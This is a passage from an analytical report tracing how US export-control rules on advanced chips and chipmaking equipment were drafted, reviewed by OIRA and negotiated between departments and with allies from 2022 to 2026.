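| Draft under the chip rule's title | 27 Nov 2023 | Not found | Probably 4 Apr 2024, as corrections |
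| December 2024 rule | Not found | Not found | 2 Dec 2024 |
| "AI Action Plan Implementation" | 26 Feb 2026 | Withdrawn 13 Mar 2026 | Never |

### The 2022 rule

BIS officials told GAO that they began developing the first rule in spring 2022. They drew on information from the National Security Council, received that January, and on public comments about emerging and foundational technology that BIS had collected in 2018. However, BIS avoided section 1758's comment period for the rule itself.

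Commerce alone drafted the rules, according to GAO. Energy Department officials with expertise in advanced semiconductors gave BIS technical help, and BIS asked experts at companies and other agencies how to set the specifications. OMB then asked the six other departments to review the draft.

GAO described the development of the three 2022 and 2023 rules as a group, relying mostly on interviews with officials, so its account doesn't show when each department saw the 2022 text or how long it had to respond. GAO reported no disagreement between departments over any of the three rules. However, it had set out to describe the departments' roles and the steps BIS took, and a dispute that officials chose not to mention would not appear in its account.

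The White House announced the policy's aim before BIS released the rule. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States would no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and would seek as large a lead as possible. BIS later told GAO that his remarks had previewed the rule.

Commerce had also imposed some of the restrictions without a rule, by using "is-informed" letters to tell particular companies that they needed a licence. In 2022 it sent these letters to the chip designers Nvidia and AMD and to the toolmakers Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA. Such letters let Commerce bypass the lengthy process of writing a rule, and the restrictions in them later became rules for more companies, according to The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*. Some of the restrictions therefore applied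 to those five firms before the interagency review of the October rule.

### Two reviews in October 2023

OMB posted the equipment rule on its website on 4 October 2023, according to a Reuters story carried by VOA and Fox News. US officials had already warned China to expect new rules that month. A source told Reuters that the administration wanted to publish the equipment rule and a companion chip rule together, but OMB had not yet posted the chip rule. OIRA received the chip rule on 10 October, according to Reuters' *Rule curbing AI chip exports to China under final review* (2023).

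OIRA cleared the equipment rule on 13 October, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves BIS Interim Final Rule on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), a post on a blog that follows federal rulemaking. It cleared the chip rule early the following week. Chemical Facility Security News (2023) called this "an extremely quick turnaround". OIRA labelled both drafts "consistent with change", so the text of each changed during review.

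BIS released both rules on 17 October, so OIRA had the chip rule for at most seven of the 90 days that Executive Order 12866 allows. By comparison, OIRA spent 63 days, from 11 June to 13 August 2024, reviewing a BIS interim final rule on quantum computers and other advanced technologies, based on the dates in Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves New BIS IFR on Advanced Technology Export Controls* (2024).

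Former officials told Reuters that the reviews were short because OMB generally doesn't post an export control rule until the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy have agreed on its content. If so, the date on OIRA's list comes near the end of the negotiation, and a one-week review could follow months of argument.

The unnamed former officials were describing the usual practice, not these two drafts, but their account fits what happened in 2023. Before OIRA had received the second rule, the administration was already planning to release both at once, which would have been risky if a department still had serious objections. Seven days would also be very little time for other departments to study a long technical rule they had never seen.

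The former officials did not say that Homeland Security, Justice or the Treasury had to agree before a rule was posted, so OMB's request for comments may have been their first formal chance to object. Reuters noted that departments can still raise issues at this stage and slow the approval.

While OIRA was reviewing the chip rule, BIS was also seeking its permission to collect notifications from exporters. The rule would let exporters sell certain less powerful chips to China without a licence if they notified BIS first. Eileen Albanese, a BIS office director, asked OIRA's deputy director, Dominic Mancini, for emergency clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act in *Request for OMB Emergency Review and Approval of Information Collection 0694-0088* (Albanese, 2023). She wrote that there was no time for the routine procedure.

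Her memo is dated 12 October, two days after OIRA received the rule. It describes the notification scheme in detail, including a performance threshold for eligible chips, so BIS had evidently settled the main features by then. The memo also says BIS would publish the rule "today", but the release came five days later. BIS may have written the memo for use on release day or hoped to publish sooner.

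### The draft of November 2023

On 27 November 2023 OIRA received another draft, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Semiconductor Final Rule to OMB* (2023). It had the same title as the chip draft of 10 October, and OIRA again listed it as a final rule. The accompanying description, from the government's spring 2023 regulatory agenda, presented the rule as a response to comments on the October 2022 rule, although BIS had already responded to those comments in October 2023.

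The title and description don't reliably show what the draft contained. The title is the agenda's title for the shared RIN, 0694-AI94. In October, OIRA had listed the chip draft under that same title and as a final rule, although BIS's memo of 12 October used a shorter title and called the draft an interim final rule. OIRA probably copied the title from the agenda both times.

The most likely outcome is the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security published under the same RIN on 4 April 2024. It corrected inadvertent errors in both October 2023 rules and added clarifications. It took effect the same day, with comments due by 29 April. A Commerce official said on 28 March that the rule would probably appear the following week, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Hoping to Publish Chip Corrections Rule Soon, Official Says* (2024).

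But only the RIN and the title link the November draft to the published corrections, and no known OIRA record shows how the November review ended. BIS could have withdrawn that draft and submitted another. If the November draft is the one that was published, the corrections came out 129 days after OIRA received them, compared with 15 days for the chip rule they corrected.

The comment period might account for some of the delay. The final deadline for comments on the October 2023 rules was 17 January 2024, seven weeks after OIRA received the draft. BIS answered some of the comments in the April rule, and probably wrote at least some of those answers while the draft was at OIRA.

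### The December 2024 rule

Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Working on 'Follow Up Rule' for Chip Export Controls, Official Says* (2024) reports that Sharron Cook, a BIS policy analyst, told an advisory committee in June 2024 that the bureau was working on a follow-up rule to address comments on the October 2023 controls. Officials were also negotiating new restrictions on equipment sales, which became part of the December 2024 rule and the Entity List rule issued with it. BIS designated the December rule as not significant, which may be why no OIRA dates could be found for it. Press reports are therefore the main evidence of what departments wanted.

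The clearest reported split between departments was over Chinese chip factories linked to the technology company Huawei. Two unnamed US officials said in a report carried by Stars and Stripes (2024) that Commerce was receptive to toolmakers' requests to relax the planned controls on those factories. The White House and the departments of State, Energy and Defense objected, and the relaxation was dropped. A third unnamed official disputed part of this account, saying that industry lobbying "was not part of the interagency calculus".

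Both sides of that account could be partly right. Commerce might have favoured a narrower control for its own reasons, such as keeping US firms competitive, and the third official did not deny that departments disagreed. But none of the three officials was identified by department, so readers can't tell whether the description of Commerce's position came from someone who opposed it.

Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under President Biden, described a similar disagreement on the record. He recalled in *Inside the Biden Administration’s Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* that he and Tarun Chhabra, a National Security Council official, "argued all the time", though they agreed on the direction of the policy. According to the article, the officials' core dispute was whether to use broad restrictions or targeted measures that left industry more flexibility. The article does not tie Estevez's remark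 to a particular rule, so the remark is better evidence of a general pattern of disagreement than of any detail of the 2024 dispute.

Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury do not appear in these accounts of the dispute, although all three had reviewed the earlier rules.

Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research wanted to keep selling to three Chinese companies that the US government had linked to Huawei. At a meeting in Washington in spring 2024, they argued that they had already earned $6 billion from selling equipment to the three and planned to sell billions of dollars more, two government officials told The New York Times (*How U.S. Firms Battled a Government Crackdown*). The administration rejected their request in the December rules. The rejection matches the outcome that officials described in Stars and Stripes, but the companies' request does not show that any department supported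 it.

Industry seems to have had more success over which other firms went on the Entity List. The administration considered adding ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), one of China's largest memory-chip makers, and several newer factories owned by SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. It left them off after pressure from allies and American companies, according to the unnamed officials and analysts in Stars and Stripes. These sources did not say which departments had wanted the factories listed.

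The United States wanted Japan and the Netherlands, which have major makers of chipmaking equipment, to tighten their own controls. In summer 2024 American officials warned that they might otherwise use the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims control over certain foreign-made goods produced with its technology. Both governments considered this a draconian overreach, according to Fortune's *US preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* (2024).

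By 31 July the administration was planning to exempt Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea from the new powers, according to two unnamed sources in a Reuters story that RTÉ published as *New US rule on foreign chip equipment exports to China*. Fortune reported on 27 November that the plan still exempted allies, including Japan and the Netherlands. These reports describe bargaining between governments but don't show Commerce or any other department arguing for or against the exemption.

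The allies also objected to extending the US ban on servicing advanced Chinese factories to their own personnel. Officials said Japan and the Netherlands would have needed new legislation to impose such a ban. The two countries agreed to restrict specialised parts containing US technology, but did not agree to the full servicing ban.

In July, the sources had expected the rule in August, but BIS released it on 2 December. Stars and Stripes attributed months of delay to negotiations with allies and efforts to address industry's concerns. Officials and analysts said China had used the delay to stockpile tools and components.

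Advance disclosure weakens BIS's stockpiling argument for skipping the proposal stage. The press reported the outline of the 2024 plan four months before the rule took effect, and in 2023 US officials told China to expect new controls. Skipping the proposal still had some value, because a formal proposal would have revealed much more, including exact specifications and product names. But the news was enough for buyers who only needed to know that equipment might soon become harder to buy.

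### Meetings between OIRA and companies

Readers can check OIRA's published meeting records to see whether companies met its officials about the chip rules, which press accounts of lobbying don't establish. The spring 2024 meeting that the New York Times described was probably not one of these meetings, because the administration was still considering whether to cut off the sales and the rule was more than six months away.

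Companies also had little time to make their case to OIRA in 2023. A company that learned of the equipment rule from the Reuters story of 5 October had eight days to request a meeting, get a slot and prepare before OIRA cleared the draft. For the chip rule, companies had a week at most. The spring 2023 regulatory agenda gave no earlier notice of the equipment rule because it did not list it. Companies would have had far more time if they had lobbied Commerce or Congress months earlier.

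### Drafting and clearance since 2024

BIS sent another AI export rule for interagency review in early December 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). The rule appears to have been the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a worldwide licensing system that BIS published on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office.

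The Trump administration said it would replace the framework with something simpler. OIRA received a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" on 26 February 2026, and BIS withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that OMB's website gave no reason for the withdrawal. A US official said the text was only ever a draft and the discussions had been preliminary.

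A former official gave a different explanation in Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, saying the withdrawal probably reflected differing views within the administration on how to lead the world in AI while protecting national security. One option in the draft was to make large chip exports depend on foreign investment in US data centres or on security guarantees. The former official did not say what position any department took, and the word "likely" in the Reuters account suggests the explanation was an informed guess.

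The draft's withdrawal 15 days after OIRA posted it is hard to reconcile with the practice that former officials described in 2023, in which Commerce, State, Defense and Energy agreed on a draft before it was posted. Reuters reported that Commerce had sent the draft to other agencies "for feedback", which suggests that they were still negotiating. It's also possible that the four departments had agreed and the White House then objected.

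Agreement between departments does not guarantee action on the Entity List either. An interagency committee approved adding CXMT to the list during Trump's second term, but officials held off, Reuters reported in a later story carried by WDEZ. Four people familiar with the discussions said the administration was divided over whether to crack down on Chinese memory-chip makers. Apple had argued that it needed Chinese memory, while Micron, an American competitor of CXMT, had pressed lawmakers for more restrictions.

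The November 2026 rule on remote access departed further from the earlier pattern. The Bureau of Industry and Security described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to GAO, Commerce drafted the 2022 and 2023 rules, the Treasury was one of several reviewers, and the council supplied information at the start.

BIS did not explain why the Treasury took on this role or what its own staff contributed. The wording could simply describe who wrote the rule, or it could be a way for BIS to distance itself from a rule it had to issue because the legal authority belongs to Commerce. Before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that Commerce was finalising the rule, so BIS may have handled the last stages even if others wrote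 the text.

Politics may have mattered too. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. BIS announced the rule without mentioning OIRA or saying whether State, Defense and Energy had agreed to the text.
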